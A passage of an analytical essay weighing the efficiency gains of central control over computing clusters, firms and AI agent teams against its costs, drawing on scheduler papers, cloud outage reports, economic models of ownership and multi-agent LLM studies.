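Google also needed guarantees across the whole cell less than other owners might. Schwarzkopf and colleagues write that fairness between users was not a primary concern and business needs mattered more. They left fairness guarantees for future work, describing them as an area where "centralized control makes life easier".

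### Choosing with old information

Some systems have no common record. Sparrow, a scheduler developed at Berkeley and published in 2013, contacts machines at random instead. To place ten tasks, it might leave reservations in the queues of twenty machines. When a reservation reaches the front of a queue, the machine contacts the scheduler, and the first ten machines to do so get the tasks.

Many schedulers can work at once if each checks only a small sample of machines, as in Sparrow, but this can bring back the waste that pooling is meant to remove. In a busy cluster, all twenty machines in a sample may have long queues while others stand idle. When Thiyyakat and colleagues simulated a workload from Yahoo, jobs under Sparrow had delays about 12.5 times as long as under Megha. Both systems had several schedulers, but Megha's could choose from the whole pool.

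Keeping schedulers informed takes messages and time, even when there is only one central scheduler. *Dodoor* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2025) measured how much old information matters. Each scheduler picks two machines at random and compares them using its own copy of a shared record. The comparison combines how well the task fits beside each machine's existing work with how long that work is likely to take. A separate service collects changes and sends out a new copy after every 100 placements.

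When the record is old, having each scheduler choose from only two random machines spreads the work out. If every scheduler instead picked the machine that looked least busy overall, they would all send work to the same one until the next update.

Da and Kalyvianaki tested Dodoor with five schedulers and 100 machines of various sizes. Dodoor sent 55 percent fewer messages than a method that checks the load on two machines before every placement, and 66 percent fewer than Prequal, which saves recent results for reuse. On requests taken from Microsoft's Azure cloud, it also completed up to 33 percent more work in a given time than the other randomized methods.

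The researchers then varied the number of placements between updates from 25 to 150. More frequent updates cut the average time to finish a task by up to 7.1 percent. But with an update every 25 placements, the schedulers handled far more messages, and the slowest decision took 31 milliseconds. An operator therefore has to decide how fresh the information needs to be. The tests left out central schedulers, so they don't show how much a randomized system loses by comparison.

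Machines can even divide up work without a central scheduler if they all follow the same rule. In Grammenos, Charalambous and Kalyvianaki's *CPU Scheduling in Data Centers Using Asynchronous Finite-Time Distributed Coordination Mechanisms* (2021), each server starts with two numbers, its workload and its capacity. It repeatedly passes part of each number to its neighbours and adds what it receives to what it kept. On every server, the ratio of the two numbers gradually approaches total workload divided by total capacity. If three servers have capacities of 10, 20 and 30 and the total workload is 30, each arrives at a ratio of 0.5, so they take 5, 10 and 15 units of work.

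This plan comes close to the optimum without a central scheduler, even when messages arrive late. But it is designed to balance load, which is a simpler problem than packing tasks onto as few machines as possible. Balancing load also keeps every server switched on, so the plan would be a poor way to save idle power.

### Larger pools at Meta

Facebook used to divide its datacenters into clusters of about 10,000 machines, each with its own management system. Moving work between clusters was slow because the owner of each job had to arrange it. When Facebook wanted to replace one cluster's hardware in 2016, owners completed half of the moves within 7.5 days, but the last took 87 days. Much of the cluster stood idle in the meantime.

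*Twine* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, designed for up to a million machines, that manages all the datacenters in a region together and can move jobs between them automatically. Twine still divides the decisions among several schedulers, each responsible for certain business units' quotas, and all of them draw on one regional pool of free machines. The largest scheduler handled about 170,000 machines, and Facebook was moving towards smaller ones so that a failure would affect fewer jobs. The part of Twine that assigns machines also considers several jobs at once and checks for clashes before committing, much as Omega does.

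Larger pools let Facebook keep less spare capacity. A job spread evenly over 12 main power switchboards needs about 8.3 percent spare capacity to survive the loss of one, but only 1.7 percent if it is spread over 60 switchboards in five datacenters. Tang and colleagues report that merging separate reserves, including those for software updates and growth, improved utilization by about 3 percent. This gain comes from pooling, and several schedulers could share it.

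Getting teams to join the pool took central authority, though. Facebook created its shared pool in 2013, but few teams used it in the first six years. The company then let teams adjust machine settings to suit their programs, moved its main web service into the pool, and finally required every team to move. The pool's share of Facebook's machines grew from 15 percent in January 2019 to 56 percent in October 2020. It isn't clear how much of this growth came from the requirement and how much from the improvements to the pool.

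Facebook also tried running Twine across regions, but decided to replace the cross-region systems with a looser federation of regional ones. Network connections between regions are slower, so a machine in one region is often a poor substitute for a machine in another. By 2024, the company had millions of machines in more than 20 regions, according to Meta's *Evolving Cluster Management* (2024).

For training AI models, however, Meta did build a global scheduler. Previously, Meta's engineers chose a region for their data and ran their training jobs there. Some regions had long queues while others had GPUs to spare. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as were available. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatic placement reduced this ratio to 0.98.

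Most of the work behind this improvement happens before anyone submits a job to MAST. Every day, a planning program uses past demand to decide which data to copy to which regions. The extra copies increase storage use by about 75 to 125 percent, which Meta considers worthwhile because GPUs are so expensive.

In MAST, the queue and the rules are central, but regional schedulers work out the placements. MAST puts engineers' jobs in one global queue and ranks them by priority, waiting time and the team's past use. Managers set each team's priority and quota. The scheduler in each suitable region plans a placement for the job at the front of the queue and scores the plan. A plan scores best if it doesn't interrupt any running jobs, and the region with the highest score gets the job.

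With MAST, jobs hold 98 percent of available GPU time, but Choudhury and colleagues give no earlier figure for comparison, and a GPU that a job holds may still be doing little. In a simulation of eight hours of work, they compared MAST with a simpler design that sent each job to the region with the lowest demand relative to supply, without checking which running jobs it could interrupt there. Under the simpler design, up to half of the high-priority jobs missed their targets in busy hours. No more than 1.3 percent of all jobs missed theirs under MAST.

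The overload figures compare Meta before and after MAST, which changed two things at once. It copied data so that each job could run in more regions, and it took the choice of region away from engineers. Meta didn't test letting engineers keep that choice while showing them each region's queue or charging them more for busy regions.

Training jobs have since grown. In 2024, MAST managed roughly 100,000 GPUs in total and placed each job within one region. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) describe single jobs at Meta that use more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, and they expect future jobs to span regions. Their program searches for the best way to divide one such job among buildings. In tests and simulations, it made training up to 65 percent faster than with Meta's usual settings. When one job fills most of a pool, separate schedulers have little left to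 decide.

### A shared view or a single decider?

Much of the saving seems to depend on schedulers having good information about the whole pool, so more central control doesn't always reduce waste. Omega has no central allocator, yet it placed jobs that the Mesos design, which has one, could not. Omega's schedulers could choose from the whole cell and didn't lock each other out. The simpler alternative to MAST had a central program that chose a region for each job, but the program lacked the information to choose well.

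None of these studies compared how many machines one scheduler and several schedulers would need for the same work in the same pool, so there is no reliable figure for how much more a single scheduler saves. The extra saving is probably small for ordinary jobs, as long as scheduling decisions are quick and the pool isn't nearly full.

A single planner has a clearer advantage when it can plan several large jobs together. Suppose region X has 100 free GPUs and region Y has 60. Job 1 needs 60 GPUs and can run in either region, while job 2 needs 80 and can run only in X. MAST considers one job at a time, so it might put job 1 in X and leave job 2 waiting. A planner that considered both jobs would put job 1 in Y and job 2 in X, so both could start at once. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but they didn't build a global planner because they doubted it could handle so many machines.

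## What costs of central control does a measure of waste leave out?

Google keeps its Borg cells separate mainly to limit the damage from failures and mistakes, although larger cells would need fewer machines. It could probably build larger cells, since Verma and colleagues write that whenever Borg has approached a size limit, engineers have managed to remove it. On a day without failures or mistakes, separation only increases the number of machines needed, so a machine count doesn't measure its benefit.

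### How separation limits damage

Suppose a company has ten cells, and each fails on a given day with a small probability q. Let the harm be the square of the number of cells down. One failed cell then causes 1 unit of harm, because the other nine can take over most of its work. Ten failed cells cause 100 units, because no cell is left to take over the work.

If the cells fail independently, the expected harm is 10q + 90q², where the small second term is the extra harm from days when several cells fail. If one controller runs all ten cells and fails as a whole with the same probability, the expected harm is 100q. With q at 1 percent, the expected harm is about 0.11 for independent cells and 1 for the single controller. The company loses an average of a tenth of a cell per day in both cases, so a measure of average lost capacity would be the same for both.

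To do as well as separate cells, the single controller would have to fail about a tenth as often as each of them. A company may be able to achieve that, since it can put more effort into one controller than into each of ten. Google keeps the Borgmaster, the program that controls a cell, available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. If the lead copy fails, another usually takes over in about ten seconds. But copies of the same program protect better against a broken machine than against a bug or a bad instruction, which can affect all of them.

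Separation is also worse for jobs that need all ten cells at once. Any single failure stops such a job, so independent cells would stop it about ten times as often as one controller would.

Borg also limits the harm a failed controller can do inside a cell. If every copy of the Borgmaster fails, running tasks continue, although users can't submit new jobs and Borg can't move tasks off broken machines. When many machines become unreachable, Borg restarts their tasks elsewhere only gradually, because it can't tell whether the machines have failed or only the network between them. A measure that counted only unfinished work and idle machines would give an optimizer no reason to wait.

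### When separate systems fail together

Separating cells limits the harm from a failure only if the cells share little that can fail. Suppose each cell in the example still fails with probability q, but a tenth of that probability comes from a shared cause that stops all ten. The expected harm then nearly doubles, from about 10q to about 19q. Three large cloud outages each had a shared cause of this kind.

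In June 2019, Google lost much of its network capacity in the eastern United States for about four hours. Google Cloud (2019) explains that the programs controlling the network ran on several clusters in each location, and that each cluster had its own management software. A separate program automated maintenance and could stop the jobs on a cluster. A bug let it do this to several clusters at once, even in different locations, and two configuration errors let it stop the network's control programs too. The network ran without them for a few minutes before routes between locations disappeared. Engineers' repair tools then had to share the congested network with other traffic.

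The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 began with blank fields in a quota policy, according to Google's report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces. In each region, a program checked incoming requests against quotas and other policies stored in a regional database. Google had installed a new version one region at a time, but this didn't expose the version's faulty code because no existing policy triggered it. Two weeks later, Google added the policy with blank fields. The databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded their database.

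AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure at Amazon's cloud business that October. In its Northern Virginia region, one program produced plans listing the network addresses customers use to reach a database service called DynamoDB. Three other programs, each in a different zone, applied the plans. One was delayed and overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address. None of the three could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand, and they restored the addresses in about two and a half hours. But other AWS services depended on the database, and customers had trouble starting virtual machines for about 14 hours, though machines already running kept working.

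| Outage | What was shared | What was separate | Changes announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2019 | A maintenance program that could stop many clusters | Each cluster's management software | Clusters reject such orders, and the network runs longer without its control programs |
| Google, June 2025 | Quota policies, copied worldwide in seconds | The checking program and database in each region | Policies spread gradually, and requests go through if a check fails |
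| AWS, October 2025 | One address plan for the region | Three programs that applied the plan | AWS fixes the timing fault and adds protection against incorrect plans |

None of these systems had a single controller for everything. Both companies had divided their systems, but something could still reach all the parts. The AWS case is weaker evidence against central control than the other two, because the fault arose from three programs changing the same record, and a single program would have had no others to conflict with. Outage reports don't count the failures that central automation prevented, so they can show how faults spread but not how often central control makes things worse.

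### What Microsoft paid for isolation

Microsoft has evidence on both the benefits and the costs of dividing control. *Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure in the network that links its datacenters. One controller used to choose the main routes for the whole network, and a bug made it withdraw all of them. Traffic fell back on simpler routes, some of which used misconfigured links, and a second bug delayed the recovery. Standby copies of the controller had accurate information about the network and could have routed the traffic correctly, but only the lead copy was allowed to act.

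Since 2020, Microsoft has divided the network into slices, each with its own controller. Every controller collects its own measurements and plans routes for the whole network, but it can change routes only in its own slice. Microsoft chose the number of slices by weighing how much traffic the network could carry against the "blast radius", the share of the most important traffic that one controller's failure would put at risk. The divided system carries about as much traffic as the old one and reduces losses from controller failures by 60 percent.

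Separate controllers can produce plans that don't fit together. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, found that controllers' estimates of demand in a large cloud network differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all pairs of endpoints. Suppose one controller sends 100 units of traffic by a northern route and 50 by a southern one, while the controller of the next slice has planned for the reverse. The northern route then receives 50 units more than the second controller allowed for. Mismatches like this could overload links by 30 percent, although Krishnaswamy and colleagues had thought in 2021 that they did no harm. Because the mismatches are unpredictable, an operator would need 30 percent spare capacity on every link to absorb them.

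Devraj and colleagues largely avoid this problem by changing the objective. Suppose two controllers each have to divide 100 units of traffic between two routes. One estimates the costs per unit at 10 and 10.1, and the other at 10.1 and 10. If both simply minimize cost, one puts all the traffic on the first route and the other puts it all on the second route. If the objective also includes a charge of 0.01 times the square of the traffic on each route, one controller divides the traffic 52.5 to 47.5 and the other 47.5 to 52.5, so their plans differ by only 5 units. In tests on cloud providers' networks, a method based on this idea reduced the overload from mismatched plans 14-fold without communication between controllers.

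### Headroom as insurance

Separate cells help little in a failure if the remaining cells have no room for the failed cell's work. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the others has to take on 50 percent more, so none can normally run more than two-thirds full. Google keeps headroom for failures such as the loss of a power line, and also for growth, hardware upgrades and rare events.

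Google Cloud (2026) reports that in October 2026 a cable fault cut power to one of the three zones in its London region, and the backup generators failed to start. Work that moved to the other two zones filled their spare capacity, and some customers who tried to move theirs couldn't find room. Lack of spare capacity wasn't the only cause of the harm, because control programs for the whole region also depended on components in the zone that lost power.

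Thin reserves can also turn a small fault into a large one. In November 2026, Microsoft 365 was missing nearly 14 percent of the capacity of its gateway servers, which connect users to services such as email, so each remaining server had to carry about 16 percent more. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft Teams had also moved its traffic onto the same servers, and a hidden bug made them freeze under heavy load. As servers froze, the system redirected their users to healthy ones, which then froze too, until more than 80 percent had stopped responding. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* adds that users' devices kept trying to reconnect, which threatened to overwhelm servers as they returned.

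More headroom might have kept these servers below the load that triggered the bug. But the fault could spread only because the servers took over each other's users, so this was a cost of pooling. Several separate controllers could have incurred it too. Microsoft had left gaps between regional groups of servers, but a separate fault kept the gaps from stopping the spread.

### Users who ask for too much

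A distant controller often has to rely on what users say they need, and users have good reason to ask for too much. Suppose one of the ten teams needs 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 20. It pays $1 a day for each machine it requests and loses $100 for each machine it lacks. It gains from requesting another machine as long as the chance of needing it is above 1 percent, so it asks for about 147. If the price is $10, it asks for about 126. If requests are free, it asks for as many as the rules allow.

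The controller may respond by cutting every request by a fifth. A team that expects this will ask for 184 machines to get 147, and a team that reports honestly will run short. After a while, the requests become a less reliable guide to what anyone needs.

Borg's users behave similarly. Verma and colleagues report that many buy more quota than they need, to protect themselves against shortages when their services grow. Some also request more memory than their tasks will use, because Borg normally kills a task that exceeds its request.

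Google charges more for high-priority quota, which discourages some of this. Borg also recovers much of the excess by lending idle capacity. After a task has run for five minutes, Borg slowly lowers the amount it reserves for the task towards what the task actually uses plus a safety margin. But no one can tell from a team's current use what it will need next month or how much a shortage would hurt it.

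Teams with their own machines may also hoard, but they pay for what they hoard. Central allocation creates the problem when one party requests machines and another pays for them. Some allocation rules reward truthful requests, so central control can avoid the waste from overstatement. But when users overstate their needs and the controller has only their requests to work with, a saving calculated from their true needs will be too high.

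### Who can refuse a bad order?

After the 2019 outage, Google decided that its clusters should reject any order like the one that had stopped them, regardless of its source. In effect, this moved some control from the maintenance program to the systems it managed.

The power to refuse an order is most useful when the parties holding it judge independently. Suppose a central program sends a harmful order to ten cells. If none can refuse, all ten fail and the harm is 100 by the earlier measure. If each cell has its own independent check that catches the error 80 percent of the time, two cells fail on average and the expected harm is 5.6. If all ten share one such check, they either all refuse or all fail, and the expected harm is 20.

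The generators in London had two controllers, but both ran the same logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on a line that engineers had disconnected for repairs, so both controllers treated the site as having power. Staff correctly believed it had none and tried to move it to another supply, but they had to do so through the same system, which blocked them for several minutes because of the same false reading. They then began switching to a standby supply, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

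Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a simpler form of refusal, which the internet company adopted after an outage in November 2025. If one of its systems receives a configuration it can't read, the system now keeps using the last one that worked. This wouldn't necessarily stop a program from acting on an instruction it can read but misinterprets. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Cloudflare clean-up program that took an empty value to mean "remove everything" and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it.

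A cell that can reject a harmful order can also reject an urgent security fix, and people may use a veto to protect their own share of a resource. So a company might reasonably let cells delay an order for an hour but not block it forever.

People can also lose the power to refuse or reverse decisions without anyone deciding to take it away. When a central program works well, local operators and their tools look redundant, so an efficiency objective favours cutting them. The company still has the right to take back control, but like the town whose council no longer understands its own water valves, it may have nobody who can do so in time.

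### Can a better objective include these costs?

A defender of central optimization could reply that all these problems come from a poor objective. If outages are expensive, the company should add their expected cost to its measure of waste, and the optimizer will then leave headroom and keep cells separate wherever doing so lowers the total. Engineers already do some of this. Microsoft weighed blast radius against traffic, and Devraj and colleagues' extra charge makes separate controllers more compatible.

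Headroom is probably the easiest cost to include, but even its value can be very uncertain. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a six-hour outage costs $11.1 million. Suppose a company could prevent such outages with reserve machines costing $2 million a year. The machines would pay for themselves if they prevented at least one every five and a half years.

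If the company has had no such outage in ten years, its records aren't enough to determine what the reserve is worth. Even if outages occurred at an average rate of three per decade, the company would have about a 5 percent chance of going ten years without one. The reserve could therefore plausibly be worth anything from almost nothing to $3.3 million a year. The company could learn more from near misses and from deliberately switching off parts of the system as a test, but the largest failures often combine several faults that nobody thought to test together.

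The value of isolation is harder to estimate because it depends on links that engineers may not know about. Before June 2019, anyone calculating it from Google's design would have treated the clusters as independent. In the ten-cell example, that assumption gives an expected harm of 10q instead of 19q. Unknown links usually make simultaneous failures more likely than engineers would expect from the design, so such calculations will tend to undervalue isolation.

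An operator may also leave out harm to others. During the June 2025 outage, some of Ventrata's checkout orders and payments failed. After the 2019 outage, Google Cloud invited customers to apply for credits under their service agreements, but a credit on a cloud bill may not match what a business loses when it can't take payments. An optimizer that counted only Google's costs would therefore buy too little protection, even if it forecast outages perfectly.

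Operators often set fixed limits instead of penalties. Borg limits how many of a job's tasks can be down at once during maintenance, and AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer (which spreads traffic over servers) can remove when health checks fail. These limits don't require an estimate of how likely a particular fault is. But someone still has to choose them, and an optimizer built to reduce waste will tend to operate at or near the limit.

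The ability to refuse is the hardest of these to measure, because much of its value comes from cases in which the objective is wrong. Suppose a controller scores plans by machines saved and has found the plan with the highest score. Refusing that plan can't improve the score, so the controller would value a veto at zero or less unless its calculation allowed for errors in its data or objective. A company could estimate how often such errors occur by reviewing past plans, but the reviewers would have to judge those plans by something other than the controller's score.

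## Would more capable AI remove the limits on central control?

A central controller may also do badly because it knows too little, can't think through everything it knows, or has trouble getting people to carry out its plans. Economists have long used these limits to explain why no single planner runs a whole economy well and why firms stop growing. AI could weaken all three limits.

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as which truck is about to make a half-empty journey, and people often can't put what they know into words. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that human reasoning is bounded, so even a planner who had all this information couldn't weigh every option. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding partners and negotiating with them is costly, and a firm avoids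 some of that cost by giving orders. But each extra activity makes a firm harder to manage, so the firm grows only until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model of ownership to ask what happens when AI weakens the limits Hayek and Simon described. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. All three parties can put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then run the cafés and divide the proceeds. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one.

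Ownership matters because an owner can still earn something if negotiations with the others fail, which makes effort more rewarding. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in a random order. The managers can work together only through headquarters. In a third of the possible orders, a manager arrives last. In a sixth, she joins only headquarters. In the remaining half, headquarters hasn't arrived yet, so she can earn only from what she owns.

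Let v be what a little more effort by a manager adds when she works with headquarters and one café. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times larger this becomes when headquarters directs both cafés. Local autonomy, α, is the share of v that she can achieve alone with her own café. Leaving out the third of the orders that give the same result either way, her reward for extra effort is

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
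- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her café.

The first is larger if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ must be above 1.6, so directing the cafés together must raise the value of her extra effort by more than 60 percent.

This condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better. Each party bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the benefit, so everyone does too little, and stronger incentives for all of them raise the total. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés. If λ is above 1 + 3α, the managers do too. Below that, central ownership makes the managers try less hard and headquarters try harder, so it could still be better if headquarters' work matters much more than the managers' work.

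The result changes if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred and a café is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café while only the first manager is cooperating, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive under both arrangements, but central ownership takes away the managers' αv/2, so it is worse, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can turn the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own along with the cafés, however, the first condition applies again.

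The model provides limited evidence about day-to-day control because the three parties always eventually agree to run the cafés together, whoever owns them. Ownership only affects how hard they work before that agreement, so the model doesn't show that separate owners would fail to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that AI could carry knowledge from headquarters to the managers, which might make separate ownership workable where it wasn't before. Google's Omega did something similar by giving every scheduler a copy of the whole cell's record.

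### How much can headquarters handle?

To include Simon's limit, the model gives headquarters N cafés but lets it coordinate only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to be above 2.49 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only above 1.24 if it can handle all ten. An AI system that doubled headquarters' capacity would make central ownership much easier to justify. If the chain then grew to 20 cafés, the threshold would rise to 2.44.

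As before, the formula leaves out part of what headquarters gains, so central ownership may be the better choice even below the threshold. But this result is less certain than the one for two cafés because it adds up the managers' incentives. When headquarters can handle only five cafés out of ten, the other five managers have less reason to work hard. Adding up the incentives assumes that extra effort by the first five makes up for this, but effort usually brings diminishing returns.

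Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, partly because some language models can now read up to about a million tokens (word fragments) at once. But a model may not be able to use all the text it can read. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a test in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of text as with short texts. Those models are now old, but the difference between reading and using information is likely to matter for a planner with a whole company's records.

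### Evidence from shops

Some companies centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These cases fit the theory well, because easier access to information moved decisions from local managers to headquarters.

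Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's other evidence is about large firms gaining market share. The four largest US retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow, more in sales than in staff. But a large chain can leave many decisions to its stores, and firms also grow for reasons unrelated to information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main example of an AI system in charge is a small shop that Anthropic let one of its models run. The shop failed to make a profit.

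Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better than machines at handling rare cases and reading faces. A local controller, human or AI, can act before a message could reach the centre and come back. Laws may require human judgment, or people may prefer it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will probably cover a shrinking share of the economy. That decline seems more plausible for skills that AI can learn than for delays set by the speed of light or rights protected by law.

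Even knowledge that is easy to pass on may not reach the centre, because the people who have it may not want to share it. The teams in the last section could easily have written down how many machines they needed, but they did better by exaggerating. Managers also have less reason to acquire knowledge if headquarters can copy it.

### Workers who all want the same thing

AI workers might avoid many of the coordination costs that limit the size of human firms. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considers companies staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about any mental work a person can. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, but the costs of coordinating human workers grow faster than their number. Dai attributes much of this to people wanting different things, which leads them to hide information, compete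 for credit and need supervision. Dai argues that if every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, these costs almost disappear and the firm can keep growing.

One of the gains Dai mentions comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes a part for $20, and another turns it into a product at no further cost. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units. If each company maximizes its own profit, the first charges $60 for the part and the second charges $80 for the product, so they sell 20 units and earn $1,200 between them. A merged company would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600, and customers would also be better off because of the lower price.

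On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some countries might therefore put all their productive resources under one AGI, and others would have to follow or fall behind. But the example doesn't support an argument this broad, because the two companies could get the same gain without merging if the first sold parts at cost and charged a fixed fee, like the power plant and the factory in an earlier section.

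Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AGI at about human level that reliably does what its principal wants. He objected that shared aims don't put all the information in one place. In his experience of large companies, disagreeing with the company's plan was less of a problem than the plan being too large and complex to understand. He also doubted that ordinary companies would take over, because competition law limits them. He worried more about governments that no longer answer to their people. He didn't think competition would force every country to centralize, since a country can survive even if its economy is less efficient than another's.

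Dai replied that copies with the same values can ask each other for the truth, so sharing information should be much easier among them than among people with conflicting interests. If the whole plan is still too complex, the company can run its divisions almost like separate firms, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination brings a clear gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger problem. Dai also argued that less efficient countries would lose influence to their rivals even if they survived, though he recalled that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets.

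In Dai's answer about divisions, each division would make most of its own decisions, so much of the central control would be lost. His argument therefore supports giving all the workers the same aims more strongly than it supports having one party decide everything. Omega's schedulers, for example, already made separate decisions while working for one owner.

There is some evidence that copies of one model can coordinate with little communication. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that had to divide up goals exchanged their rankings once and then settled conflicts independently. Copies of one small model reached the same decision 96.6 percent of the time, and copies of another did so 99.0 percent of the time. The task was narrow, with a limited set of choices, and copies that reason alike may also make the same mistakes.

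Longer tasks have caused more trouble. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular systems of cooperating language-model agents. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of tasks, and the researchers identified 14 kinds of failure, including repeated steps and lost conversation history. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in these systems share a coordinator and a workspace. They had no separate owners with competing interests, so removing conflicts of interest doesn't remove every coordination problem. The models were weaker than today's, and some of these failures may have become rarer.

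### One agent, a coordinator or a group of equals?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of organizing agents, including a single agent that does all the work, a coordinator that divides the task among other agents and checks their results, and a group of equals that exchange arguments over several rounds. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave every arrangement the same tools and the same cap on total work. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

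| Task | One agent | Coordinator | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Teams with a coordinator and teams of equals never differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the equals do better on three of the five tasks. Whether a task is given to one agent or several matters much more. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but in the Minecraft task each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although only the agent doing the crafting had useful work.

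On a sixth test, of command-line tasks, a coordinated team solved 27.8 percent, a single agent solved 34.4 percent, and agents that worked separately without comparing results solved 35.0 percent. Working separately was by far the worst arrangement in Minecraft, however, at 17.0 percent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for the command-line and software tests, so small differences there mean little.

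An objective that takes computing use into account would often favour the single agent. It took about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a coordinated team and 26 for equals, and by the researchers' measure it achieved about three times as many successes per token. A coordinator seemed to stop more errors from spreading than a debate among equals did, but this had no statistically significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences.

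Their most reliable finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks. If this holds in general, better models will make teams less useful. But teams may not help even when a single agent is weak. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested two such cases in customer service, and the coordinated team did worse than a single agent by 13 and 22 percentage points. Customers revealed what they needed a little at a time, so the coordinator couldn't divide up the work in advance.

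Newer comparisons of central and separate control also give mixed results. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much a central planner left for other agents to decide and found no setting that was best for every kind of task. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that planned for themselves generally did better than robots under a central planner. In one case, the central planner misjudged how far the work had progressed and left every robot idle. The researchers were testing their own decentralized system, so another central planner might have done better.

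### Why a single agent can lose

In theory, one agent with all the information should never do worse than a team with the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves this with a version of the imitation argument. A single agent could write the messages that the team members would send each other, then answer from them as the team does. The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it has read.

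The researchers tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and the best of five team designs answered 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the text with random words, the single agent still did better than a team working in sequence, but when they replaced 70 percent, the team did better.

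A single agent can also have trouble when it has good information but too much of it. Anchan and Sen describe an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time and has to keep everything it has read in view. In their example, its chance of an error rises from about 1 percent on the first transaction to 5 percent on the twenty-second and 19 percent on the hundredth. The alternative is to bring in a new agent after every five transactions and give it a short summary, but each handover loses information, which has about the same effect as a 2 percent chance of failure.

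| Transactions | Chance that one agent makes no error | Chance with a fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | close to 0 | 16% |

These error rates are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured real ones for one model on a ledger task. They used the measured rates to predict that handing over would be worthwhile beyond about ten transactions. It was worthwhile at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the only lengths they tested.

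Simon's limit on attention therefore applies to current AI agents too, although more capable models may raise it. The limit doesn't necessarily lead to separate control. The agents in the ledger task work one after another on a single plan, and one agent could get much of the same benefit by summarizing its own work and removing the rest from its context.

### Adding more agents

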